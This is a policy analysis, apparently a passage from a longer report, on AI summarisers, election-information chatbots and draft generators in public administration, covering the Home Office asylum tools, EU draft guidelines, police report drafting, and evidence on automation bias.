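All these tests scored answers without following voters to see whether anyone missed a deadline, so they measure only how often an assistant could do harm.

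According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5% of American conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting. Most of these users wanted information, but people were much more likely to ask for help choosing in judicial races and ballot measures. Answers probably have more influence in those contests, because voters know less about a county judge than about a candidate for governor.

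Perhaps few people ask chatbots outright whom to vote for. Anthropic found such requests in about 0.01% of American conversations in a September sample, though that was more than a month before the election. Surveys elsewhere suggest that the practice is not negligible. According to a figure cited in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026), nearly 5% of voters had already used a chatbot to decide how to vote before the British local elections in May. One in ten Dutch citizens had planned to do so in 2025.

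The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a voter who used to read the local paper to work out which candidates shared his values. Using AI "felt easier", he said, but he wasn't sure everything was correct. The researcher David Rand told the newspaper that the models persuade people because they offer facts, or claims that sound like facts, and explain them well. People want the same qualities in a search result, so an assistant can change a voter's mind even when persuasion isn't the aim.

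Researchers could measure the effect directly by randomly giving some voters a chatbot and others ordinary search results, testing what both groups believe, and then checking public records to see who voted. But if about half of the voters turn out and the chatbot changes turnout by only 0.1 percentage points, a standard experiment would need roughly four million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the change. Among 159 million users, the same effect would change the number of people who vote by 159,000.

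It is more practical to study only people who got a wrong answer, since the effect on them should be much larger, and to estimate separately how many such people there are. Take ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU and suppose that 1% of them ask how to vote before an election. If 5.9% of the answers are misleading, as in the American sample, and one in fifty people who get such an answer fails to vote because of it, the calculation is:

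159.1 million × 0.01 × 0.059 × 0.02 ≈ 1,900 lost votes

If the figure is one in five instead of one in fifty, the estimate is about 19,000. The 1%, the one in fifty and the one in five are all invented, and ChatGPT's error rate may be lower than the American average. The least certain figure is the share of misled people who don't vote, which accuracy tests can't measure.

### Too remote, or too many people to ignore?

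The case against oversight starts with the user, who decides whether to act on an answer before it can do harm. She can check a deadline on an official website, and she may hear the right date from a friend or a campaign. The calculation above also leaves out people who vote because a chatbot explained registration clearly. All seven services in Gardner's test use AI, so the results don't show whether people would make fewer mistakes with a plain list of links.

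Providers can also fix some problems voluntarily. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a partnership with the American organization Democracy Works to display reliable voting information when people ask about registration or polling places. This is a sensible remedy for questions with one correct answer, but it depends on the provider's goodwill and covers only the United States.

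The argument that a search assistant is remote from real-world effects is weaker when users don't check its answers, and much of its appeal is that it saves them from checking. An assistant may also give the same wrong date to everyone in a district, whereas friends tend to make different mistakes. In a close local race, even a few hundred such answers could matter.

AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024) argued early on that hundreds of small mistakes accumulate, erode the truth and could frustrate voters until they give up. The models it tested are long out of date, and its claim that voters might give up was conjecture. Some aggregate harms also fall on people who never used the assistant. The EBU cites the Financial Times, which reported a fall of 25% to 30% in readers arriving through search. If answers replace visits to news sites, publishers lose income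 even when every answer is correct.

But if accumulated harm were enough to require oversight, almost any product with 100 million users would qualify. Even a weather app does some harm in total when its rain forecasts are wrong. A large number of users means that a small effect on each would matter, but it isn't evidence that the effect exists.

The DSA's duties suit this uncertainty fairly well. They require a provider to look for effects and to let auditors and researchers examine what it finds, but they don't require human review of each answer, which would be impossible at this scale. If an assessment shows that wrong voting answers are common, the provider must take steps to reduce them. It seems reasonable to require this of a service used by a third of the EU's population before anyone has proved that it leads to lost votes.

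The number of users is a poor criterion for deciding whether to oversee search tools that officials use. A policy-search tool for asylum caseworkers, like the one at Britain's Home Office, could never come near 45 million users. But each answer may affect whether someone can stay in the country, so oversight of such tools has to depend on what they do in the individual case.

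## Summarisers: condensing files for people who decide

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gives asylum caseworkers a second AI tool alongside the policy search. It summarises the transcript of a claimant's interview. Unlike a country's policy notes, which cover everyone who flees that country, a transcript concerns one person and may contain most of her evidence. A summary has to leave out most of the transcript, perhaps including the fact her claim depends on.

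### How a summary can change a decision

In an invented case, a man tells his interviewer that police detained him twice, for "a few days" in 2019 after a protest and again in 2022 after he joined an opposition party. He first gives the wrong month for the 2019 arrest, then corrects himself. A summary of this interview could damage his claim without recommending anything.

If the summary omits the 2022 detention, every remaining sentence may be true, but the caseworker could conclude that the police lost interest in him years ago. If it mentions both detentions but opens with the wrong month, she may read the rest as the account of an unreliable witness. Tone can also raise doubt, as "he claims that police detained him" does more than "police detained him". If the model turns "a few days" into "three days" and his written statement gives five, the caseworker will see a contradiction that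 the model introduced.

She could catch all of these by reading the whole transcript, but she needs only the passage about 2019 to check the three days. She has to read everything to notice a missing detention, and the tool exists to shorten that work. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes her less likely to read the whole transcript.

### What counts as neutral in the EU draft

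The EU's high-risk list includes AI that helps authorities examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, this covers early steps such as analysing what an applicant said in an interview. But the Commission exempts systems that transcribe interviews, translate transcripts or produce "neutral summaries for the file", because it regards these as preparatory tasks. A system loses the exemption if it advises on next steps, suggests an outcome, adds something the applicant didn't say, assesses credibility, or links the applicant's statements to the law.

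In the invented case, "three days" would be an added element. Saying that the man's dates are inconsistent could count as judging his credibility, and noting that his party membership may qualify as a political opinion under refugee law would link his statements to the law. Leaving out the 2022 detention breaks none of these conditions.

That is odd, because the Commission is strict about omissions in similar examples. In the visa-file example, exempt filing software may not hide or rank documents, and software that extracts a travel route from someone's phone must present all the location data without favouring any of it. No summariser could meet such conditions. The Commission also considers that a system materially influences an examination if it uses the substance of a live case to prioritise evidence. Keeping ten facts out of a hundred looks like prioritising, and the Commission doesn't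 explain in its example of the neutral summary how a system should choose the ten.

Language models sometimes add details that aren't in the source. If one such addition ended the exemption, hardly any summariser could keep it, but the example gives no figure for how many are too many. Since classification depends on intended purpose, the Commission may mean that occasional errors don't count. A provider that meant to build a neutral summariser could then keep the exemption even if the result was poor.

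In courts, the Commission distinguishes transcripts from summaries. Software that turns recordings of hearings into text is not on the high-risk list, even if it separates the speakers, corrects legal terms and later helps a judge find where a topic came up. The Commission accepts that such a transcript may become part of the evidence and that mistakes in it may affect fundamental rights. For example, if the software drops "not" from a witness's answer, it reverses the testimony. But its purpose is technical, so in the Commission's view it doesn't help the judge research or interpret the facts. The Commission adds that the classification could change if AI then summarises the transcript or selects the key arguments.

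An asylum office's transcription tool, by contrast, is on the list but exempt. Providers must still register exempt systems, so the asylum tool needs an entry in the EU database and the court's tool doesn't. Entries for asylum tools go into a closed section that authorities can see but the public can't.

### The Home Office pilots

The Home Office tested its summariser and its policy search in 2024, each in two decision-making units that were available to take part. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives these figures:

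| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

Caseworkers reported their own times. The summariser reduced the time spent reviewing a transcript by 32%, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. The policy search saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 minutes when the caseworker wrote the decision.

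Specialists checked every interview summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The Home Office then put a sample of decisions through its normal quality checks. For both tools, it found similar proportions of sound decisions with and without the tool, and concluded that neither appeared to affect decision quality.

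This is weak evidence about everyday use of the summariser, because specialists had already removed the worst summaries. The pilot was also small. If caseworkers grant about half of all claims, comparing all 334 cases with all 95 would give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the evaluators could easily have missed a five-point effect on the grant rate.

None of the 11 caseworkers whom the evaluators interviewed felt that the summariser had influenced their decisions. They may be right, but they are poorly placed to judge the effect of omissions, because a caseworker who never learned of the 2022 detention can't tell whether leaving it out changed her decision.

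The survey received only 26 responses. Of those respondents, 77% said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought they contained the right amount of information. Six people (23%) were not fully confident in what they read, even after the specialists' checks. Some caseworkers complained that the summaries didn't show where in the transcript the information came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple.

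Nobody measured the policy search's accuracy in the same way. Of the respondents, 79% were confident that its answers reflected the policy notes accurately and 5% were not, but a user can be confident in a wrong answer. Users of the search must open the full policy document before they rely on it, a safeguard that the summariser lacked. But policy notes already condense the evidence about a country, so a caseworker who opens the full note still doesn't see the original evidence.

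### Do officials still decide?

The government's main defence is that caseworkers still read the evidence themselves. Norris, then the responsible minister, told Parliament in a written answer (*Asylum*, 2026) that caseworkers can't use the summariser to decide a claim and must read all the evidence. The department's quality assurance includes checking whether they considered every document submitted.

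Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, sees a tension between this rule and the time savings. The 23 minutes saved were time spent reviewing the transcript, so he concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That is probably too strong. A caseworker who returns to a case after several weeks may read the transcript faster if a summary has reminded her of the story, and users did describe it as a refresher. But the pilot couldn't show whether caseworkers read faster or skipped pages. The Home Office could investigate this by recording which parts of a transcript caseworkers open and for how long.

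Caseworkers also have reasons to hurry. *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, includes a July 2025 survey of 252 decision-makers, in which 84% thought senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output and 2% thought they prioritised quality. Most respondents also considered two hours too short for a thorough interview. The inspectors found cases in which interviewers hadn't properly explored important facts, and even an accurate summary can't restore a fact that the interviewer never asked about.

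Caseworkers' own mistakes are a reason not to compare the summariser with a perfect reader. According to the same inspection, in the year to October 2025, before most caseworkers had the tool, the Home Office's quality checks rated 6% of sampled decisions as unsatisfactory and wrong. Some of those caseworkers may have missed evidence that a good summary would have highlighted. The department could use the 6% figure as a baseline and check whether the rate has risen or fallen since.

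### The legal objections

Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, commissioned barristers to examine both tools before the summariser's full rollout. The resulting paper, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), starts from the legal requirement that a decision-maker look at all material facts. Both tools write new text instead of indexing the existing text, so they may leave out some of those facts.

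A caseworker who relies on an incomplete summary may fail to consider relevant evidence. If the summary contains a mistake, she may base her decision on a material error of fact. The barristers argue that either failing could make a refusal unlawful. They add that the Home Office could breach its duty to make proper inquiries if it does not examine how accurate the tools are and how they affect decisions.

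The Home Office can answer the first two arguments by showing that caseworkers read the transcript, but this doesn't answer the barristers' argument about fairness. They believe claimants have a right to know that the Home Office uses AI on their claims, and to see the summaries. According to an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the department gives claimants no details of its processes or tools, and didn't change this when it introduced AI. A claimant may correct the record of his interview, as Illingworth notes, but not the summary. Yet the man in the invented case would notice the missing detention at once, while a caseworker would have to read the transcript to find it.

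The opinion is advice to a campaigning organisation, not a court ruling, and is based on public information. Its concerns include the Home Office's departure from the government's own AI Playbook, a guide for public bodies. Open Rights Group reports that the department later confirmed it had not followed the Playbook's principles.

### What happened after the rollout

All asylum decision-makers have had the policy search since July 2025 and the summariser since April 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that both use GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

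Specialists at the Home Office checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. According to Illingworth, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. Summaries that fail or raise a concern go to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed, or 15% of the original sample. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the campaigners' view that both failure rates are significantly higher than the pilot's 9%.

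The comparison is shaky because the pilot and the rollout used different tests. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete. Since the rollout, a summary has failed if the checker finds it useless for getting oriented in the case or scores it low for consistency. Checkers also rate whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a bad score on that question can't make it fail, according to a Home Office reply that Illingworth quotes.

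A well-written summary that omits the 2022 detention could therefore pass. A checker might still reject it as useless for orientation, so the failure rate may include some omissions, along with accurate summaries that were confusing. The Home Office would need to publish the scores for each question before anyone could tell how often the tool leaves out something important.

Open Rights Group criticises the department for checking only about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. That share matters less than it seems for estimating a failure rate, because a random sample of 203 gives a margin of error of about six percentage points whether there are 7,000 summaries or 70,000. But checking a sample doesn't protect claimants whose summaries weren't checked. If all 70,000 cases had a summary and 15% were unfit for use, caseworkers would have received more than 10,000 unfit summaries, and nobody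 knows how many decisions those changed.

Caseworkers can report problems to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. They may have found few errors, not looked for them, or been too busy to write. For the policy search, even the specialists' testing has stopped. In April the minister described it as ongoing, but in August his successor confirmed that it had ended. The department logs every question caseworkers put to the search, so it could resume testing with real queries.

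In October 2026, Open Rights Group called on the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. The borders inspector has asked the organisation for more information while choosing topics for next year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The inspector hasn't confirmed an investigation. The Home Office says the tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information, and has promised to publish updated evaluations.

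### The same care records with the gender changed

A summariser can have a low average error rate and still treat one group worse than another. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025), a researcher at the London School of Economics, looked for such differences in summaries of care records. He took the records of 617 older people from a London local authority, created versions with the person's gender swapped, and had language models summarise the male and female versions.

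He tested two models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, and two older ones from the same companies, BART and T5. He compared the sentiment and themes of the summaries and how often particular words appeared in them.

Llama 3's summaries showed no gender differences on any measure, and the older models' summaries varied somewhat with gender. Gemma's showed the largest differences. Its summaries of the male versions focused more on physical and mental health and used more direct language, while its summaries of the female versions more often played down the person's needs.

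If a social worker used Gemma's summaries to decide how much help someone needed, a woman could receive less care than a man with the same record. Rickman compared texts rather than care decisions, so his study doesn't establish that this happened. Both newer models are also well behind today's best, and their successors may behave differently.

The method will stay useful longer than the results for these models. It compares summaries of the same record with only the gender changed, so any difference beyond the model's random variation comes from that change. A council can run the test before any social worker sees a summary. The council couldn't find such differences by reading the product description, because a provider could have offered either Llama 3 or Gemma for the same neutral purpose.

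Asylum files are harder to test this way. Changing a claimant's nationality also changes the danger he would face at home, so a good summary might emphasise different facts. Testers could instead change his name or make his answers less fluent, as long as everything relevant to the claim stayed the same.

### Where medicine draws the line

Health authorities treat summaries and transcripts differently because summaries are harder to check. In April 2025, NHS England published guidance on ambient scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and write notes. Under the guidance, a tool that only produces a transcript, which a clinician can easily verify, is probably not a medical device, but one that also uses generative AI to summarise the consultation probably is.

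NHS England expected summarising tools to have at least Class I status with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK. Class I is the lowest risk class. Manufacturers of Class I products have duties, but they normally assess the products themselves, so a tool can have this status without anyone outside the company having tested its summaries.

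The MHRA's general guidance on software starts with whether a product has a medical purpose. A program that only stores or displays patient records is normally not a medical device, but decision-support software that applies automated reasoning to a patient's data, for example to calculate a dose, usually is.

American law puts more weight on whether the clinician can check the reasoning. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that gives clinicians recommendations is not a medical device. Among other conditions, it must not analyse medical images, and the clinician must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently. The Act also excludes administrative software and some record-keeping functions. Companies that make tools for transcribing consultations and writing notes have generally sold them as documentation software, without clearance from the Food and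 Drug Administration (FDA).

The Home Office's pilot summaries had no references to the transcript, so they would have done badly on a test of whether the reader can check them. With references, a caseworker could have traced "three days" to "a few days" in the transcript within seconds. But references would not have helped her find a detention that the summary left out.

### Can anyone recognise a neutral summary in advance?

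An authority can check some of the EU draft's conditions before anyone uses a summariser. Its instructions and a few sample outputs should show whether it is designed to recommend outcomes, score credibility or cite the law. That evidence is enough to remove the exemption from products that openly do any of these.

The choice of facts is harder to judge, partly because the draft's conditions are in tension. Which facts matter in an asylum interview depends on refugee law. A summariser built without reference to that law might drop a passing remark about a cousin's political party and keep a long description of the journey. If the provider instructs the model to look for facts relevant to persecution, the selection will probably improve, but it will then reflect a link between the applicant's statements and the law. An authority would at least need to see the provider's instructions to the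 model, and the Home Office has refused to publish its own instructions.

Only testing can show whether the output is neutral. Before seeing the summaries, experts could list the material facts in a set of old files, then count how many each summary omits or alters. They could add a test like Rickman's for tone and emphasis. An office would still need the kind of comparison described earlier, with two decisions on the same file, to find out whether the remaining flaws change decisions.

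Such tests can only put an upper limit on the error rate. If experts find no missing material fact in 300 randomly chosen summaries, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Among 70,000 summaries, up to 700 could then lack a material fact. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the experts would have to check about 3,000 summaries and find no such omission.

A provider can afford to test its summariser more easily than each office that buys it can, so the EU could reasonably make its exemption for neutral summaries conditional on test results. Like the EU's exemption, Colorado's exclusion for tools that solely summarize is weak because it relies on a description of the task. Test results would apply only to the version tested and to similar files, so a provider that changed the model or its instructions would have to test again.

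## Draft generators: writing text that a person signs

A draft generator writes the first version of a text that a person then edits and signs, whereas a caseworker who receives a summary still writes the decision herself. At the benefits office, a case handler who has decided to refuse a claim asks the model to draft the letter. Most of the rules discussed so far don't cover that letter because the decision came first. But the letter has to give reasons, and the case handler may not have worked them all out before she asked for the draft.

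### Finished text and first versions

If the model only corrects the grammar in the case handler's letter, the reasons are all hers, but if it writes the first draft, it determines which facts appear, in what order, and on what grounds the office refuses. Suppose she refused the claim because the claimant quit his job, and the draft adds that he did so "without first raising the problem with his employer". That phrase will stay in the letter she signs unless she notices it and remembers the email in the file that contradicts it.

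The claimant uses the reasons in the letter to decide whether to appeal. If the letter gives a reason that the case handler never considered, the claimant may argue against the wrong point in the appeal, or give up because the refusal looks stronger than it was.

A draft has more influence when it is written before the person decides, as Nevada's drafted appeal rulings are. The draft must then either refuse or approve, and the person who signs it needs a reason to change it, which she may not have in a close case.

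### Judgments and letters under the EU draft

The European Commission gives several drafting examples for courts in its draft guidelines:

| Tool | Classification |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment, or its reasoning, from the facts and submissions | High-risk |
| Drafts decisions in small claims, or orders to pay an undisputed debt, from case data and templates | High-risk, with no exemption |
| Suggests passages for repetitive cases, based on the outcomes of similar ones | High-risk |
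| Compares a judge's own draft with the file and points out facts it doesn't address | On the list but exempt |
| Proofreads a judgment or improves its style without changing the content | Exempt, if it is on the list at all |
| Helps a court turn a judgment into a press release | Not on the list |

The second row is the strictest. When nobody disputes a debt, the judge has little left to decide, and a template will usually produce the right order. The Commission still refuses an exemption because the draft is so close to the decision and affects it. That seems defensible for orders to pay, since a debtor who never opened the court's letter may also appear not to dispute the debt. But a tool for disputes over a few hundred euros is then subject to the same requirements as one that drafts child custody judgments.

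The tool in the fourth row must be at least as capable as the one in the second, because it has to read a whole file and recognise which facts a judgment ought to mention. It is exempt because the judge has already committed herself to a view. It may prompt her to check whether she has considered the second witness, but may not suggest how to assess his testimony. The classification here depends on the order of work, not on the model's capability.

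Asylum decisions get similar treatment. Software that corrects the grammar of a decision and makes its terms consistent, after an official has finished the assessment, falls under the exemption for improving finished work. It loses the exemption if it "infers or formulates legal or factual grounds not explicitly stated".

The Commission's examples for public benefits don't include a decision letter. The asylum example suggests that a tool could be exempt if it only puts the case handler's recorded reasons into good prose, but not if it supplies the reasons. A provider can hardly know in advance which its product will do, because one case handler may type three sentences of reasoning and another only "refuse, quit job". Colorado's exclusion for tools that solely draft doesn't depend on where the reasons came from.

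### How software drafts a police report

The best-studied draft generators write police reports. The best-known product is Draft One, from Axon, an American maker of body cameras and Tasers. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Software transcribes the audio from the officer's camera, and the officer enters the type of crime, its severity and whether there was an arrest. A language model, GPT-4 at the time, then writes a narrative with the background, the officer's actions, the suspect's reactions and the basis for suspicion or probable cause.

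An officer's reason for acting is the legal ground for a search or an arrest. An officer who writes her own report has to remember why she stopped the car, and she will struggle to write that sentence if she can't. A generated draft can give her a plausible reason taken from the transcript before she has tried to remember.

Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that a police report is often the only official record of an incident. Prosecutors and judges use it when they consider charges, pretrial detention and plea bargains. In a California Senate press release, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association complained that police narratives too often "become the default truth".

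Axon's Draft One writes police reports from audio alone, according to the digital rights group EFF, which investigated the product in July 2025. If an officer sees a man reach into his jacket and says nothing, the draft can't include it. The software inserts bracketed placeholders where the officer should add what she saw. Axon tells customers that officers must review the report, fill in the placeholders and sign off on its accuracy, but EFF found that officers could delete the placeholders instead of filling them in.

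In *Reporting Live*, an interview about the product, a company representative describes a feature that departments can also turn on, which plants obvious errors in the draft that the officer must remove before submitting it. This catches officers who haven't read the draft, but it is a poor test of whether those who have read it would notice that "he pushed past me" has become "he pushed me", since that sentence looks normal in a police report.

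In the EU, a product like this would probably not count as high-risk. The Act's entries on law enforcement cover uses such as lie detection, profiling and assessing the reliability of evidence, but not writing up an incident. A tool that drafts the grounds for an arrest would then carry none of the high-risk duties, all of which would apply to a tool that drafts an order to pay an undisputed €200.

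### Time saved and accuracy lost

Axon's Draft One made no significant difference to how long police officers took to write reports in a 2024 experiment in Manchester, New Hampshire. Axon's publicity had quoted an officer whose agency spent 82% less time on reports. To test this, Adams and colleagues randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use the tool and 43 to write as usual, and timed 755 reports. A second analysis, covering 6,084 reports over a full year, gave the same result.

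Before the trial, an average report took about 55 minutes, so the publicized 82% reduction would have saved about 45 minutes. The researchers designed the trial to detect a saving of ten minutes, so it could have missed a saving of three or four minutes, but not one of 45.

Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Writing at the speed of hype*, surveyed the participants afterwards, and about half of those who had used the tool nevertheless thought it had saved them time. This is a reason to be cautious about departments' own figures. KQED reported that police in Fort Collins, Colorado, had measured eight minutes per report with Draft One and 23 without, but officers may have chosen to use it for the simplest incidents, which a randomised trial would have prevented. EFF reported that police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped the product after three months because reviewing drafts reduced the time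 saved.

The software behind these timings is out of date, and a better model may need fewer corrections. But careful review takes time with any model, as it does with Nevada's appeal rulings.

Adams and his colleagues later tested report quality by giving 80 reports from a randomised trial, 20 of them drafted with the tool, to 92 supervisors who had approved reports for an average of almost 22 years. The supervisors didn't know which reports were AI-assisted, and when asked to guess, they did no better than chance. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, quotes Adams's estimate that the tool moved a report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th.

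The evidence for a difference in accuracy is moderate. The p-value is 0.038, which is unimpressive for one of six separate ratings, and there was no reliable difference in overall quality. All six ratings favoured the conventional reports, but they aren't independent, because a supervisor who dislikes a report tends to mark it down on everything. If they were independent coin flips, the probability of all six agreeing would be 2 × (1/2)^6 ≈ 0.03, so the actual probability of agreement by chance is higher. The supervisors also judged how accurate a report seemed, without comparing it with the recording.

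The reviewers approved about 22% of the reports in both groups, even though they rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate and less complete. They weren't approving reports automatically, since they would have sent almost four in five back. The ACLU finds the ratings reassuring and concludes that AI prose doesn't fool experienced managers. The approval rates are less reassuring, and they matter more for oversight because approval lets a report go to the prosecutor.

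Axon ran its own double-blind comparison, in which 24 outside experts each reviewed ten narratives, and found its drafts at least as good as officers' reports. Axon chose the qualities the experts rated, and neither study measured how many false statements ended up in signed reports.

### Disclosure laws in California and Utah

California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, directly regulates AI-drafted police reports. Under section 13663 of the California Penal Code, such a report must name the AI program and state that it was written fully or partly with AI. The officer must sign to verify that she reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it processed. Utah's SB 180, from 2025, requires a disclaimer and a certificate of accuracy but, as EFF describes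 it, has no requirements about drafts.

This is a very specific effect criterion. The law applies because the text goes into a police report, regardless of which model produced it or how the provider describes the product. It also avoids Colorado's difficulty with material influence, since nobody has to show that the draft changed a decision.

The duty to keep the first draft is the most useful part. When EFF investigated Draft One in 2025, the product didn't store first drafts, so nobody could later tell the officer's sentences from the model's. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) lists a retention report for original drafts, which suggests that the company now stores them. A defence lawyer can now look for sentences that the officer left unchanged.

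Under the law, a draft is not an officer's statement, so a lawyer who finds that the draft contradicts the report probably can't argue in court that the officer contradicted herself. This is fair to officers, who shouldn't have to answer for words they deleted, but it also lets an officer disown a draft that may have shaped her memory of the event.

The law's definition of AI covers software that drafts from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, but it may not cover an ordinary chatbot that drafts from a few typed notes. The law also doesn't require anyone to test how accurate the drafts are, and relies on the person who signs to catch errors.

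### Two court orders withdrawn in 2025

Two American federal judges withdrew orders in July 2025 after lawyers in the cases found serious errors. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had ruled in a lawsuit by a drug company's shareholders. His opinion got the outcomes of some cases wrong and contained quotations that didn't appear in the decisions it cited. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in schools. His order misquoted the law and named people who weren't parties to the case.

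Both judges explained what had happened in letters that October to Senator Chuck Grassley, who had asked whether AI was involved. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT without permission, and one of Wingate's law clerks had used Perplexity to help draft the order. Both judges said the text had gone out before their usual checks were complete, and they tightened their procedures.

Each order had a named judge, who could be asked about it and who withdrew it, so a defender of signatures can argue that the system worked in the end. But lawyers for the parties caught the errors, and they had the time and motive to look up every citation. Someone who receives a refusal letter from a benefits office usually has no lawyer. The letter also cites facts from their file, which they may never have seen, rather than published cases that anyone can check.

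The EU's strict position on judgment drafting might not have helped either. The intern and the clerk used general-purpose tools, and the providers of such tools can avoid being covered by consistently ruling out work for judges.

### Do doctors correct drafted replies?

Hospitals offer better evidence than courts on how people use drafts, because many American doctors now receive AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In a 2024 study, Shan Chen and colleagues at Mass General Brigham had six cancer specialists answer 100 invented patient questions, first unaided and then by editing drafts from GPT-4, a model that is now outdated. The doctors judged 58% of the drafts fit to send as they were. They thought that, if sent unedited, 7.1% could lead to severe harm and 0.6% to death, mostly because the draft didn't make clear how urgently the patient needed care.

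The doctors' edited answers resembled the drafts more than they resembled the answers the same doctors had written unaided, so both the draft and the doctor's judgement determined what the patient would read. This doesn't make the edited answers worse, as the drafts often contained useful explanations that a busy doctor would have left out.

In 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues had twenty primary care doctors answer 18 simulated patient messages with the help of drafts. They had planted errors, such as outdated medical information, in four of the drafts. Depending on the message, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the flawed draft unedited. On average, they missed about two thirds of the errors. The sample was small, so the exact figures are uncertain, and doctors may take less care with invented patients than with their own. Still, the result is evidence that qualified reviewers don't reliably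 catch mistakes.

In everyday use, doctors may be choosier. Patricia Garcia and colleagues followed 162 clinicians at Stanford in 2023, again with an early model, and found that they used only about a fifth of the drafts, so most had no influence. But rejecting an unhelpful draft is easier than finding the one wrong sentence in a helpful one. As drafts improve, doctors will probably accept more of them.

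### Automation bias among trained people

Research on automation bias is older than language models. In a 2012 review, Kate Goddard and colleagues pooled studies of software that advises doctors and found that wrong advice made a wrong decision 26% more likely. This shows that the problem doesn't depend on fluent prose.

Training is the usual remedy. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all previously trained in using AI, six cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice in three of the cases contained deliberate errors. That group scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors who got correct advice, although everyone was free to ignore the advice.

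The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap could come from correct advice helping the second group, not from wrong advice misleading the first. This distinction makes little difference to an office that can't tell good drafts from bad ones. The quality of the software's output affected the quality of the doctors' decisions, which wouldn't have happened if they had checked everything independently.

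### Suggestions that change the writer's opinion

Review can also fail because the assistant changes the reviewer's own opinion, which a count of errors would not reveal. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and that the researchers had set to favour one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue for it as those who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, their stated opinions had also moved towards the side their assistant favoured.

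The model in that experiment, GPT-3, is long out of date. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later found the same kind of shift on other political questions in two experiments with 2,582 people. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. Biased suggestions during writing shifted people's views more than reading a list of arguments for the same side.

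Neither experiment involved officials or decisions about individuals. A case handler has a file and a legal test to guide her, and she writes dozens of letters, so one suggestion may affect her less than it affects someone giving an opinion on social media. But if the effect carries over even partly, she would sign in sincere agreement with a view that the draft had helped to create. Neither asking her whether she agrees with the text nor checking the audit trail would reveal that influence.

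Officers may also remember less of an incident when they review a report than when they write one, as Adams argues in Just Science's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast on police use of AI. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, most fears that an officer will testify a year later, "the AI wrote that, I signed it." Neither cites a study of police officers for this effect, though the general link between writing and memory is plausible.

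### What the signature is worth

The case for leaving draft generators alone is that a named person answers for the text. She can refuse to sign it, and she has a motive to check it because her employer can discipline her and a court can question her. But the findings above cast doubt on her ability to catch errors. Biro's doctors were professionally responsible, and they still missed most of the planted errors. The ACLU (2024) raised the same doubt early on about police officers, asking how many errors would slip into reports.

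As with summaries, the fair comparison is with what the same person would have produced alone. Let e be the share of drafts with a serious error, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and h the share of her own unaided texts with a serious error. If she adds no errors of her own while editing, the draft generator reduces errors when:

e × (1 − c) < h

Suppose a reviewer catches one error in three, roughly as in Biro's experiment, and 5% of the texts she writes herself contain a serious error. If 6% of the tool's drafts are flawed, 4% of the texts she signs will be, so the tool helps despite her poor checking. If 12% are flawed, 8% of the signed texts will be, and the tool does harm. A very accurate tool can therefore reduce errors even when the reviewer is weak. But the result then depends on e, the quality of the drafts, which a rule that only requires a signature does not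 control.

A second reviewer helps less than one might expect. If a supervisor also caught a third of the remaining errors, the 8% would fall to about 5%. She wasn't at the scene, though, so she can catch a muddled sentence but not a missing gesture or a wrong reason for the stop.

Changing the order of work is easier than making people more vigilant. On the podcast, Adams recommends that officers start with their own notes or a spoken account, let the model tidy these, and then review every sentence. A benefits office could likewise have case handlers record the decision and its reasons before the software will produce a letter. This would use up some of the time saved, but it would bring the tool's use closer to the polishing that the Commission exempts, and a reviewer could compare the reasons in the letter with the recorded ones.

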